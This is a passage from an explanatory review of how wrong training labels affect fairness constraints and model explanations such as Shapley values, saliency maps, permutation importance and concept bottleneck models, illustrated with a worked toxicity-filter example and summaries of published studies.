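Suppose group B is a quarter of the population, the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time, and annotators relabel 80% of group B's positives as negative. The left-hand side is 0.36 and the right-hand side is 0.8, so the condition holds. Among the people in group B whom the best classifier would accept, 90% are truly positive but only 18% still have a positive label. Without a constraint, the algorithm would therefore reject everyone in group B. Under equal opportunity, rejecting everyone in group B would require rejecting everyone in group A too. This would cause more mistakes on group A's correct labels than the apparent mistakes it would avoid in group B.

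Not every fairness constraint recovers the best classifier. Equalized odds fails here because a perfect classifier accepts people whom annotators wrongly labelled negative, and these people count as false positives. Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity fails as well, but their counterexample removes people from the data instead of changing labels. Sharma and Deshpande give exact conditions under which demographic parity also recovers the best classifier.

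The errors differ between groups in both models. The results are opposite because the constraint means the same thing on the observed labels as on the true ones in Blum and Stangl's model, but not in Wang and colleagues' example. In Blum and Stangl's model, e0 is zero, so everyone with a positive label is truly positive. The annotators' errors are also random, so these people are a representative sample of all true positives, and the observed true positive rate is the real one. In Wang and colleagues' example, a quarter of the positive labels in group B are wrong, so the constraint equalises a mixture of true and false positive rates.

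The same reasoning applies in reverse to a toxicity filter. If annotators mark some harmless dialect comments as toxic but never miss a toxic one, every comment labelled non-toxic really is non-toxic. The observed false positive rate is then the true rate, and a developer should equalise it instead of the true positive rate.

Real label bias may not be this simple, even when it runs in one direction. In Obermeyer and colleagues' hospital data, the cost label missed sick Black patients whose care had cost little. If many of them had trouble getting to a doctor, they probably also had fewer visits and tests on record. A model that uses those records would score these patients lower than equally sick patients with high costs. The patients with a positive label would then not be representative of all patients in need, and equal true positive rates on the cost label would not guarantee equal true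 positive rates on need.

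## What an explanation shows when the training labels were wrong

People use explanations of a classifier to learn about the model or about what it predicts. A doctor who sees that a model gave a lot of weight to a patient's blood pressure may conclude that the model relies on blood pressure, or that blood pressure matters for the disease. The conclusion about the model is sound if the explanation describes the model accurately. The conclusion about the disease also requires the model to be right about the disease, and a model trained on wrong labels may not be.

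In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish two purposes of explaining a model, "model audit" and "scientific inference", and argue that much research on explanations confuses them. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or standards, while a scientist trusts the model and wants to learn from it. In their example, a researcher uses Portuguese school records to study how pupils' language skills relate to their mathematics skills. She trains a neural network to predict mathematics grades, averages its predictions over pupils with the same grade in Portuguese, and puts 95% confidence intervals around the averages. The intervals account for limited data and for the gap between her network and the best possible predictor of grades, but not for errors in the grades themselves. If teachers had marked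 some pupils too harshly in mathematics, the best possible predictor would reproduce the harsh marks, and the intervals would be no wider.

### A cue that only the annotators used

Suppose a toxicity filter receives two yes-or-no features of each comment. The feature x1 is 1 if the comment contains an insult, and x2 is 1 if it contains a certain slang word. Each is 1 in half of all comments, independently of the other. A comment with an insult has an 80% chance of being truly toxic and a comment without one has a 20% chance. The slang word makes no difference to toxicity, but it misleads the annotators, who mark a quarter of the harmless comments that contain it as toxic. They make no other mistakes. The filter learns the labels perfectly, so its score is exactly P(Y=1 | x):

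| Insult (x1) | Slang word (x2) | Truly toxic | Labelled toxic, and the filter's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 0.85 |
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 0.40 |

The last score is the 20% of comments that are toxic plus a quarter of the 80% that are not.

A comment with the slang word and no insult scores 0.40. The average score is 0.5625 across all comments, 0.30 among comments without an insult and 0.625 among comments with the slang word. The lack of an insult lowers the score by 0.2625 if it is added first and by 0.225 if it is added second, so x1 has a Shapley value of −0.244, the average of the two changes. The slang word raises the score by 0.0625 if it is added first and by 0.10 if it is added second, so x2 has a value of +0.081. The two values add up to −0.1625, the difference between this comment's score and the average. For a filter trained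 on correct labels, the values would be −0.3 for x1 and zero for x2.

The explanation is accurate about the filter, which does score comments higher when they contain the slang word. But the +0.081 measures how the word affects the annotators, so it would be a mistake to read it as a fact about toxicity.

Explanations of correctly labelled comments change too. The annotators made no mistakes on comments with neither an insult nor the slang word, and the filter gives these comments the correct score of 0.20. Yet the Shapley value of x2 for such a comment is −0.081. Because the annotators treated the word as a sign of toxicity, its absence is evidence against a toxic label.

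The explanation also can't show that the problem comes from the labels. In a different forum, the annotators might always be right and the slang word might really go with toxicity, so that the true rates are 80%, 20%, 85% and 40%. A filter trained there would have the same scores and the same Shapley values. To tell the two forums apart, a reader has to know something about the slang word that is in neither the filter nor its labels.

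### Errors that leave nothing suspicious

A reader might question the slang word because it appears in the explanation, but label errors that depend only on the true class don't introduce a suspicious feature. They turn a true probability p into a learned score of e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)p, where e0 is the share of true negatives labeled positive and e1 is the share of true positives labeled negative. A Shapley value is an average of differences between scores, so the constant e0 cancels and every value is multiplied by 1 − e0 − e1.

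If annotators randomly mislabel 30% of toxic comments and 30% of non-toxic ones, the multiplier is 0.4. The lack of an insult then gets −0.12 instead of −0.3, and the slang word stays at zero. The right features still appear in the right order, but they look less important than they are. A reader can't distinguish this from the result of correct labels in a setting where insults are a weaker sign of toxicity, because in both cases the filter would score comments 0.62 with an insult and 0.38 without one.

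Annotators can also fail to recognise something that matters, such as a coded insult. They will then label comments that contain it as if it weren't there, and a model trained on those labels will learn to ignore it. An accurate explanation of that model assigns the insult no importance. Readers are less likely to notice this omission than a word that doesn't belong in the explanation.

### Training on random labels

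The calculations above assume that the model learns the labels perfectly and that the explanation method describes the model exactly. Experiments on neural networks test whether the explanations that real methods produce depend on the labels at all.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested an extreme case by shuffling all the training labels, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven". They trained a network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which it could only do by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the real labels, using the same test images. If a method gives similar maps for both networks, the maps can't show what a network learned about the connection between images and labels.

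Maps based on the plain gradient changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while it traces the score back to the pixels, still highlighted most of the digit, and its maps would look sensible to a casual viewer. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, many pixels switched sign but the shape of the digit remained visible. The paper warns that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. An edge detector, which uses neither a model nor labels, produced pictures strikingly similar to those from some of the methods.

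A neat outline of the object is therefore poor evidence that a network was trained on good labels. But a method that passes this test may still miss ordinary label errors, since few datasets have completely random labels.

### One wrong label in ten

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tried a more realistic error rate. They switched 10% of the training labels and trained a network to tell birds from dogs, which it did with 88% accuracy on test images. For individual training images, they compared the explanation map from a network trained on the image with its correct label with the map from a network trained on it with the wrong label. On an image-similarity scale where identical maps score 1, the pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods tested. The paper concludes that such maps may not help to find mislabelled images.

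That conclusion is reasonable, but similar maps don't prove that the methods described the networks badly. A network that put every training image in its true class would have matched 90% of the labels in the altered set. This network had a training accuracy of 93.2%. If the team measured that against the altered set, the network reproduced at least 32% of the wrong labels, but not necessarily all of them. An unchanged map would be accurate for any image whose wrong label the network ignored.

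The task also had only two classes, so the pixels that count towards "bird" count against "dog". Several of the methods, including the plain gradient, show the size of each pixel's effect but not its direction. A network that has learned to call a particular bird a dog may still respond mainly to the pixels that show the bird. The map can therefore show correctly where the network responds without showing that the class is wrong.

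The same team also planted a misleading cue by placing every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it could tell empty sky from empty forest with 97% accuracy. All of these labels were correct, but this experiment is closer to the slang example than the random-error experiment is, because a feature that shouldn't matter predicted the label. This time the maps highlighted the background. Their similarity to the map expected from a network that relied on the background was 0.78 to 0.98. A stricter comparison, with a map of the background alone, gave 0.44 to 0.70 for 13 of the 15 methods and less than 0.1 for the other two.

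Saliency maps might be better at exposing a consistent labeling bias than scattered labeling mistakes, because a consistent bias creates a pattern that recurs in many explanations, while a random mistake affects one case at a time.

### Learned cues and bright pixels

A cue can also appear in a map without having been learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs and trained three sets of networks, each on a different set of images. In the first set of images, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the class. In the second, half of each had it, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks. They then applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without the watermark.

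The networks trained on the informative watermark did use it, as shown by the drop in their AUC from 0.92 when the watermark was still associated with dogs to 0.79 when it was equally common in both classes. But the maps hardly differed between the three groups of networks, despite their different training. In all three, the area where the watermark appears received about twice the importance of an average area if the test image had a watermark, and about average importance if it didn't.

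The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. This effect was statistically reliable and in the expected direction, but far too small to help someone looking at a single map.

Clark and colleagues attribute the result to salience, meaning brightness and sharp edges. When they reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values, the networks did just as well, but two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, gave the watermarked area less importance. In a second experiment, using images of animals and vehicles, most methods gave lightness more importance in brighter images, whether or not lightness had predicted the class in training.

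These results weaken the evidence from the bird and dog images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used random noise as their baseline for a meaningless map. A harder test would compare the maps with those of a network trained on both kinds of animal against both backgrounds. If that network's maps also highlighted the sky, the highlighting would not show that a network had learned the wrong cue.

Clark and colleagues tested image networks with five explanation methods at their default settings. Their results don't apply to exact Shapley values for a small model such as the slang filter, because those values are calculated directly from the model's scores. But in image classification, someone who suspects that annotators followed a visible cue should compare maps from models trained with and without that cue.

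### Whether people notice

An accurate explanation is useful only if its reader draws the right conclusion from it. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave people with machine learning experience two models that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One was trained on correct labels. In the other's training data, every image labelled positive was of a car, van or truck, as might happen if someone collected images for too broad a category. Participants studied 32 examples with both models' predictions, then judged which model was more likely to be right about each of 12 new images.

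| Explanation | Correct choices, maps shown with the examples only | Correct choices, maps shown with the new images too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | – |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Artificial "oracle" maps | 72.2% | 75.6% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, and GradCAM highlights the regions that matter at a late layer of the network. The researchers drew the oracle maps themselves, using simple rules intended to reveal the answer. None of the differences from the group without maps was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

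When participants described how the models differed, 41.7% of those with oracle maps mentioned how the faulty model treated cars, compared with 16.7% of those without maps and 12.5% of those with real ones. The study was small, and the percentages are consistent with as few as six people in the group without maps, so it could have missed a modest benefit. But the faulty model was in effect a good car detector, and a map that highlights a car looks sensible for a vehicle detector. The prediction "train or bus" on a picture of a car was the sign of a fault, and participants could see it without a map.

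In the user study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, people relied on a model's predictions when judging it. The 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with a model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. Median ratings for the three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model, and 1, 2 and 1 for a model trained on wrong labels. Participants recognised the bad model overwhelmingly because it predicted the wrong breeds. They were less certain about a model that had learned from backgrounds, which got median ratings of 2, 2 and 3, although most said that its maps didn't highlight what they expected.

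This check works only if people can tell that a prediction is wrong. The paper acknowledges that the results might differ if participants knew nothing about the task. People who share the annotators' bias will also struggle to spot the model's mistakes, because those mistakes will look correct to them.

Explanations can also make mistakes seem more acceptable. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) asked 349 people to rate from 1 to 5 how correct each of a network's classifications of handwritten digits was. Some people also saw an explanation, which showed the three most similar training images with their labels. When the network read one 6 as a 0, the explanation consisted of training images that looked like sixes but were labeled "0".

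With explanations, the average rating of wrong classifications rose from 1.62 to 1.82 in one experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the other, while ratings of correct ones hardly changed. Ford and colleagues suggest that the explanations showed the network working consistently from mislabelled data. If so, some participants noticed the odd labels and judged the network's errors less harshly because of them. The effect was small, and participants still judged the wrong classifications to be wrong.

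In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), visual explanations made people worse at guessing which wrong class a model had chosen for an image. The drop was significant for mistakes caused by similar-looking objects and by misleading context, as when a model predicts "shower curtain" because the image shows a bathroom. The paper lists incorrect labels in ImageNet as a separate category of apparent model mistakes.

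Some evidence points the other way. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), participants watched a classifier learn over several rounds. In one version, explanations marked the two most relevant pixels and gradually came to match the correct rule. In that version, 65% of participants gave a favourable answer about the classifier, almost double the share in a version with the same predictions but no explanations. The task had a simple correct rule that people could recognise in the explanations, but few real tasks have one.

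### Attributions as evidence of fairness

Label bias can reach a model's scores through other features even when attributions give little credit to a protected attribute such as race or sex, so low attribution does not show that the model is fair. Suppose the comments in the slang example come equally from two groups, and that the slang word appears in 80% of group B's comments and 20% of group A's. The groups are otherwise alike, and half of each group's comments are truly toxic. The filter does not receive the group as an input, so an exact explanation gives the group no credit. Yet if a website hides every comment that scores above 0.3, it hides 84% of group B's harmless comments and 36% of group A's. A filter trained on correct labels would hide 20% of each group's harmless comments.

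Ceccon and colleagues explain that leaving out the protected attribute, a strategy called fairness through unawareness, fails because other features, called proxy features, can reveal it. Proxy features are different from proxy labels. A single feature may be enough, such as the name on a CV, or it may take a combination, such as a person's browsing history.

Finding proxy features can itself depend on the labels. Under a definition from the US Federal Reserve, a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the target solely through its association with a group. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) criticises this definition because it makes the result depend on the prediction task. Label bias makes the problem worse. In the example, annotators react to the slang word no matter who writes it, so the word predicts their labels within each group as well as between the groups, and would not count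 as a proxy under this definition.

The credit that a protected attribute receives also depends on how the attribution method treats unknown features. Computing a Shapley value requires the model's average output when only some features are known, and two methods are commonly used to fill in the unknown ones. The interventional version draws them from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features, while the observational version draws them only from cases that match the known features. Both versions give the same result if the features are independent, as they are in the original slang example.

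Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared interventional and observational Shapley values on a model that predicted whether people would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The interventional value for body mass index was zero, but the observational value was not, because body mass index is correlated with features the model used. They suggest that observational values could reveal a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive attribute that its developers had excluded.

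For a comment from group B with the slang word and no insult, the interventional version attributes 0.081 to the word and zero to the group. The observational version attributes 0.055 to the word and about 0.02 to the group. The group's nonzero attribution is not evidence of label bias, because the numbers would be the same if the slang word really did make comments more toxic. An explanation that is "true to the data" reflects the recorded labels, whether or not they are right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the choice of version as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based explanations, so an audit that reports a group's attribution should state which version it used.

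An explanation that gives high credit to a protected attribute does not prove discrimination. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can interpret a reading better if it also has the patient's age. Common attribution methods then give age credit, although age alone does not help predict who has the disease. A model might similarly use a protected attribute to correct a measurement that is distorted for one group, and removing the attribute could make its predictions for that group worse.

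An auditor could also compare whole explanations between groups instead of examining one attribute. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose that people with the same task-relevant features should receive the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group. The slang filter's explanations depend only on the two features, so it passes this test if the slang word counts as relevant. If only insults count, it fails, because group B's explanations credit the slang word more often. The auditor therefore has to decide whether the word is relevant to toxicity, and relying on the labels would lead to the wrong answer. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that methods applied to a finished model from outside cannot certify that it is fair.

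Explanations also affect how fair people think a model is. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) showed more than 160 crowdworkers a model that predicted reoffending from the Compas data. One version used the raw data, and the other used data processed to reduce racial bias. In the raw version, the coefficient for African American defendants was 0.177, which corresponds to about 19% higher odds of being predicted to reoffend. Processing the data changed it to −0.036. People's fairness judgments depended on the style of explanation and on their existing opinions about algorithms and the use of race.

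The near-zero coefficient shows that the model made little direct use of race, not that the labels were fair. The model still used the number of earlier convictions, and Ceccon and colleagues note that policing concentrated on poorer neighbourhoods biases crime records against Black Americans. If that bias affected both the earlier convictions and the recorded reoffending, a model could learn it from the convictions without giving race any weight.

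### Explanations or validation

Rozario and Čevora (2023) argue in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* that users should base their trust on rigorous validation and on access to a system's code and training data. Explanation methods often disagree, and without an accepted way to choose between them, people may pick the explanation that fits their expectations. Some of Rozario and Čevora's consulting clients preferred the explanations to the model's output because the explanations were simpler and confirmed what the clients already believed. The paper compares a model to a new drug. Doctors prescribe many drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because clinical trials have shown that they work.

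Confirmation bias is especially dangerous when labels are wrong. A reader who shares the annotators' view of the slang word would take its +0.081 as a sign that the filter works well.

But validation usually compares predictions with labels from the same source as the training labels. On new comments labelled by the same annotators, the slang filter would be perfectly calibrated, since exactly 40% of the comments that score 0.40 would have a toxic label. Its average squared difference between score and label would be 0.172, which is better than the 0.183 for a filter that gave every comment its true probability of being toxic. The comparison with drugs holds only if the trial measures its outcome reliably, for example by counting deaths. A trial that relies on the opinion of biased doctors has the same problem as the filter.

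The call for access to training data is a stronger part of their case, because outsiders who can see the labels can also check them. Explanations can help them decide where to look. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) similarly argues that attributions are useful for diagnosing biased models in general because they describe what a model does, whether or not it should. The explanation by Ribeiro and colleagues was informative for this reason. It showed that the model used the word "Posting", which would have counted as success in a test on similar posts.

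In the slang example, about 11% of all toxic labels are wrong. A reviewer who doubts that the slang word is relevant can start with the comments that contain it but no insult, where half of the toxic labels are wrong. The explanation doesn't show which ones, so someone who isn't misled by the word has to reread those comments.

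## Explanation methods and tests that use the labels

The slang filter's Shapley values come from its scores alone, so wrong labels affect them only by changing what the filter learns. Some other explanation methods also use labels in the calculation, so a wrong label can change the explanation even if the model stays the same.

### Where labels enter the calculation

Many explanation methods withhold features from a model and measure what changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 of them, partly by the quantity each one measures. In the table below, F(x_S) is the model's output for case x when it receives only the features in S. The loss ℓ grows as a prediction gets further from its target, and the minus signs give better predictions higher values.

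| What the method observes | Quantity | Labels used | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction for one case | F(x_S) | None | SHAP, LIME |
| How close that prediction stays to the full one | −ℓ(F(x_S), F(x)) | None | L2X |
| The loss on one case | −ℓ(F(x_S), y) | The label of that case | LossSHAP, CXPlain |
| The average loss on a dataset | −E[ℓ(F(X_S), Y)] | All labels in the dataset | Permutation importance, SAGE |

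Influence functions and Data Shapley, which score training examples instead of features, also usually measure loss on labelled cases, so they are useful for finding wrong labels. Concept-based methods need a second set of labels for concepts such as "has a red wing".

A method's name doesn't reliably show whether it uses labels. In *How Reliable and Stable are Explanations of XAI Methods?*, Ribeiro, Cardoso and colleagues (2024) call a feature ranking "relevance" if it comes from the model's output and "importance" if it uses the correct labels. But they list a ranking based on lost accuracy under "relevance", even though accuracy is measured against the correct labels.

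One wrong label can reverse a LossSHAP explanation. Suppose the filter scores a harmless comment at 0.40, and the comment contains the slang word but no insult. If annotators labelled it toxic, revealing the word to the filter reduces the squared error from 0.191 to 0.141 when the word is revealed first, and from 0.490 to 0.360 when it is revealed second. LossSHAP therefore gives the word a value of +0.090, which means that it improved the prediction. With the correct label, revealing the word increases the error in both orders, and its value is −0.072. The word's ordinary Shapley value is +0.081 with either label.

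### Permutation importance and SAGE

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when one feature no longer carries information. The software library scikit-learn gives the procedure in its guide *Permutation feature importance*:

1. Run the model on a labelled dataset and record its performance.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature among the cases, leaving the labels and the other features in place.
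3. Run the same model on the altered data and record its performance again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times. The importance of the feature is the average drop in performance.

When performance is measured by a loss, a feature's importance is the loss after shuffling its values minus the loss before. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) instead divide the loss after shuffling by the loss before, so a value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature.

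The slang filter shows how much the choice of labels matters. If a share q of some kind of comment carries a toxic label and the filter scores such comments at s, the expected squared error is q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s². The table gives this error with the slang word as it was ("kept") and with its presence reversed ("changed"):

| Comment | Score, kept / changed | Error on observed labels, kept / changed | Error on true labels, kept / changed |
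|---|---|---|---|
| Insult only | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.1600 / 0.1625 | 0.1600 / 0.1625 |
| Neither | 0.20 / 0.40 | 0.1600 / 0.2000 | 0.1600 / 0.2000 |
| Insult and slang word | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.1275 / 0.1300 | 0.1625 / 0.1600 |
| Slang word only | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.2400 / 0.2800 | 0.2000 / 0.1600 |
| Average | | 0.1719 / 0.1931 | 0.1706 / 0.1706 |

The slang word appears in half of all comments, so shuffling adds or removes it in half of them. On the observed labels, the error after shuffling is the average of 0.1719 and 0.1931, or 0.1825. The word's importance is 0.1825 − 0.1719 = 0.0106. On the true labels, the error is 0.1706 before and after shuffling, so the importance is exactly zero.

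The filter uses the word despite this zero. Shuffling the word makes the scores of some comments worse and those of others better, and the changes cancel. The wrong labels also make insults look less useful than they are, with an importance of 0.141 on the observed labels and 0.158 on the true ones.

SAGE, from *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), applies the Shapley formula to the loss. Its v(S) is the reduction in average loss when the model has the features in S, compared with giving every case the average prediction. SAGE gives the slang word +0.0046 on the observed labels and −0.0046 on the true ones. The word moves the filter's scores in line with the annotators' mistakes, which reduces the error on their labels and increases it on the true labels by the same amount. Permutation importance does not detect this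 harm because a shuffled word still moves the scores, whereas SAGE removes the word's effect by averaging.

Label errors that depend only on the true class shrink permutation importance and Shapley values, but they don't make irrelevant features look important. If the filter has learned the labels perfectly, these errors multiply permutation importance, measured by squared error on the observed labels, by (1 − e0 − e1)², where e0 and e1 are the error rates in the two true classes. For a filter that uses only insults, 30% errors in both directions reduce the importance of insults from 0.18 to 0.029. Shapley values of the score fall only to 40% of their original size.

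The scikit-learn guide recommends measuring importance on held-out data, which can expose features that only helped the model memorise training cases. But if the same annotators labelled the held-out comments, the slang word keeps its importance of 0.0106. Gold labels would help more, because a feature that is important when measured against the observed labels but not against the gold ones may be a cue that only the annotators followed.

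Even with perfect labels, a feature can look important without being related to the label. In the blood pressure example from Haufe and colleagues, shuffling the patients' ages would make the predictions worse, so age would look important although it is unrelated to the disease. Faithfulness tests that delete a feature and measure the drop in performance have the same problem. Correlated features cause other problems. If two features carry the same information, shuffling either one barely worsens the predictions, so both can look unimportant. SAGE can give credit to a feature that the model never uses, as Covert and colleagues acknowledge and *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out.

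Sometimes the observed labels are the right target. Fisher and colleagues wanted to know how much Compas, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, relies on race and sex. They could not inspect the program, so they trained models to predict its scores and measured how important these variables were across all the models that predicted the scores well. They found that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors. Because the label was the program's score, errors in crime records could not distort this calculation, although they may have influenced how the program was built.

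### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts from the input, such as whether a bird has a curved beak. A second model, often linear, then predicts the class from those concepts. The concepts serve as the explanation. A user who notices a wrong concept can correct it, which researchers call an intervention, and get a new prediction.

Such a model needs a label for every concept in every training case. The usual dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Most studies use 112 concepts, so they rely on about 1.3 million concept labels. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the ten datasets used most often in 123 papers on these models. In six of the ten, including CUB, the concept labels contained annotator errors or uncertainty.

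Park, Mun and colleagues (*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025) measured the damage from label errors by flipping concept labels in CUB at random and changing species labels at the same rate. Flipping the concept labels alone did almost as much harm as corrupting both.

| Labels changed | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after a user corrects every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
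| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Small losses in concept accuracy add up because the second model combines many concepts. It also learns wrong links between concepts and species, so correcting every concept doesn't restore the original accuracy. With 40% errors, the fully corrected model still recognises fewer birds than the original model does without help. The explanations change too. For one sparrow, "grey back" lost nearly all its weight, and some irrelevant concepts gained large weights. On AwA2, an animal dataset with more than three times as many images, 20% errors reduced class accuracy only from 86.5% to 82.3%.

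The errors were spread evenly over the concepts, but about 23% of concepts lost more accuracy than average. With 40% label errors, the network was right about these concepts 39.6% of the time and about the others 98.6% of the time. Some gap was inevitable because the researchers chose the first group for its losses, but 39.6% is worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. The network may have defaulted to "absent" for concepts it could no longer detect. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most to the prediction all came from the group with above-average losses.

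Park and colleagues treated the original labels as clean, but these also have faults. In the standard version of CUB, all images of a species share the same concept labels, set by majority vote. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared these shared labels with the original per-image annotations and found agreement on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Some shared labels describe parts that the photograph doesn't show, and others ignore differences between males and females. The per-image annotations are also imperfect. A single crowdworker labelled each image, and one marked body and tail concepts on a photograph that shows only the bird's head.

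A network that predicted only what those annotators saw would therefore score about 82% on the shared labels. The 96.5% in the table is suspiciously high, because a network can reach it only by recognising the species in some other way and then predicting that species' typical concepts. When Saralajew and colleagues limited a network to small patches of the image, it used the head as evidence for concepts about the body, wings and tail. They also tested concept embedding models, which pass extra information to the second step, and found that covering the relevant body part hardly changed these models' concept scores.

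An explanation that mentions a bird's tail may therefore be based on the bird's head. This also makes interventions less reliable, because a user who corrects "curved beak" after looking at the beak changes a number that the second model has learned to use as a sign of the species.

Classifiers given the original concept annotations as input identified only 37.5% of the birds, while widely used concept models identified more than 70%. Saralajew and colleagues don't treat 37.5% as an upper limit on accuracy, because annotation errors lower the figure and photographs can contain details that yes-or-no concepts leave out.

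Wrong concept labels can also arise during training. Developers routinely crop images at random to vary the training data, and a crop can remove the beak while the label still says "curved beak". *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that wrong concept labels reduced performance by 25% in some cases. The paper's training method samples concepts from the network's own predictions and adjusts the network only when these differ from the recorded labels. The adjustments are smaller on average, and the method outperformed the standard training loss on three datasets, with and without added label errors.

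Users also make mistakes when they correct concepts. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), simulated users gave the wrong answer 20% of the time. A new model that accounted for this error rate reached an AUC of 93.7% on CUB, compared with at most 84.0% for the other models. Giving older models the error rate sometimes made them worse.

### Tests against human marks

Researchers also rely on labels when they grade explanations. People mark the part of an image or the words in a text that justify the label, and the researchers measure how well the explanation matches these marks. One common measure, intersection over union, is the area where the explanation and the marked region overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Another is the hit rate, the share of images in which the strongest point of the explanation falls inside the marked region.

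In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) argue that such tests mainly evaluate the model. They trained a network to recognise lung conditions in chest X-rays and explained it with GradCAM. They then trained two more versions, one penalised for explanations outside the radiologists' outlines and the other for explanations inside them.

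| Condition | Version of the network | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Explanations pushed inside | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Explanations pushed outside | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest) | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Explanations pushed inside | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Explanations pushed outside | 0.87 | 0.00 |

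The explanation method was GradCAM throughout, so a low hit rate alone doesn't show that GradCAM is at fault. However, the extra training acted directly on the GradCAM maps. It may have changed which parts of the X-ray the network uses, or only what GradCAM displays, and the hit rates don't distinguish these possibilities. The procedure also worked less well with three other networks and four other explanation methods, changing the match with the outlines by at most 24 percentage points and in some cases by almost nothing.

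Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, object to plausibility as a goal even when the test measures it correctly. People tend to assume that a sensible explanation accompanies a sensible decision. If developers optimise explanations to look plausible, wrong decisions will also come with convincing explanations, and users will lose a way to spot the errors. They would instead reward methods whose explanations are plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong. They also argue that copying human explanations adds nothing to transparency, since a faithful and understandable explanation already shows how the model works. This is a position paper without new experiments, but it draws on the team's earlier study of neurosurgeons, who preferred maps that missed part of a tumour to maps that included healthy tissue because they found the second kind harder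 to interpret.

Comparing explanations with human marks is still useful for some purposes. Jin and colleagues accept plausibility as a stand-in for a human reader when the aim is to find bias or check a decision. Such a test would usefully flag the word "Posting" in the atheism classifier. A hospital that buys a network together with its explanations may also want to grade the two together, as Baniecki and colleagues propose. But a researcher who wants to grade only the explanation method needs separate evidence of what the network relies on.

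Human marks can be wrong for the same reasons as labels. Haufe and colleagues note that people can miss real patterns in data and believe in patterns that don't exist. If the annotators in the slang example highlighted their reasons, they would mark the slang word in the harmless comments they had called toxic. The slang filter's explanations would match these marks, because the word is the only feature that raises its score for such comments. A filter trained on correct labels would fail the test, because its explanations would assign the word no importance. Using the same annotators for labels and marks therefore makes the biased filter look better explained as well as more accurate.

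### Synthetic data with a known answer

Researchers can avoid human marks by generating the data themselves, so that they know which features determine the true label. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, generated cases with two features and flipped 0%, 25% or 50% of the labels. In one set-up, only the first feature determined the true label and the two features were unrelated. The table shows the share of importance that models trained on 1,000 cases gave to that feature:

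| Labels flipped | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The tree identified the right feature even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With half the labels wrong, they contain no information about the truth, and the shares are arbitrary. Because the two shares always add up to one, they can't show a fall in total importance. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* reports that label errors reduced the importance of both features in every explanation method tested, and that no method matched the true importance on average.

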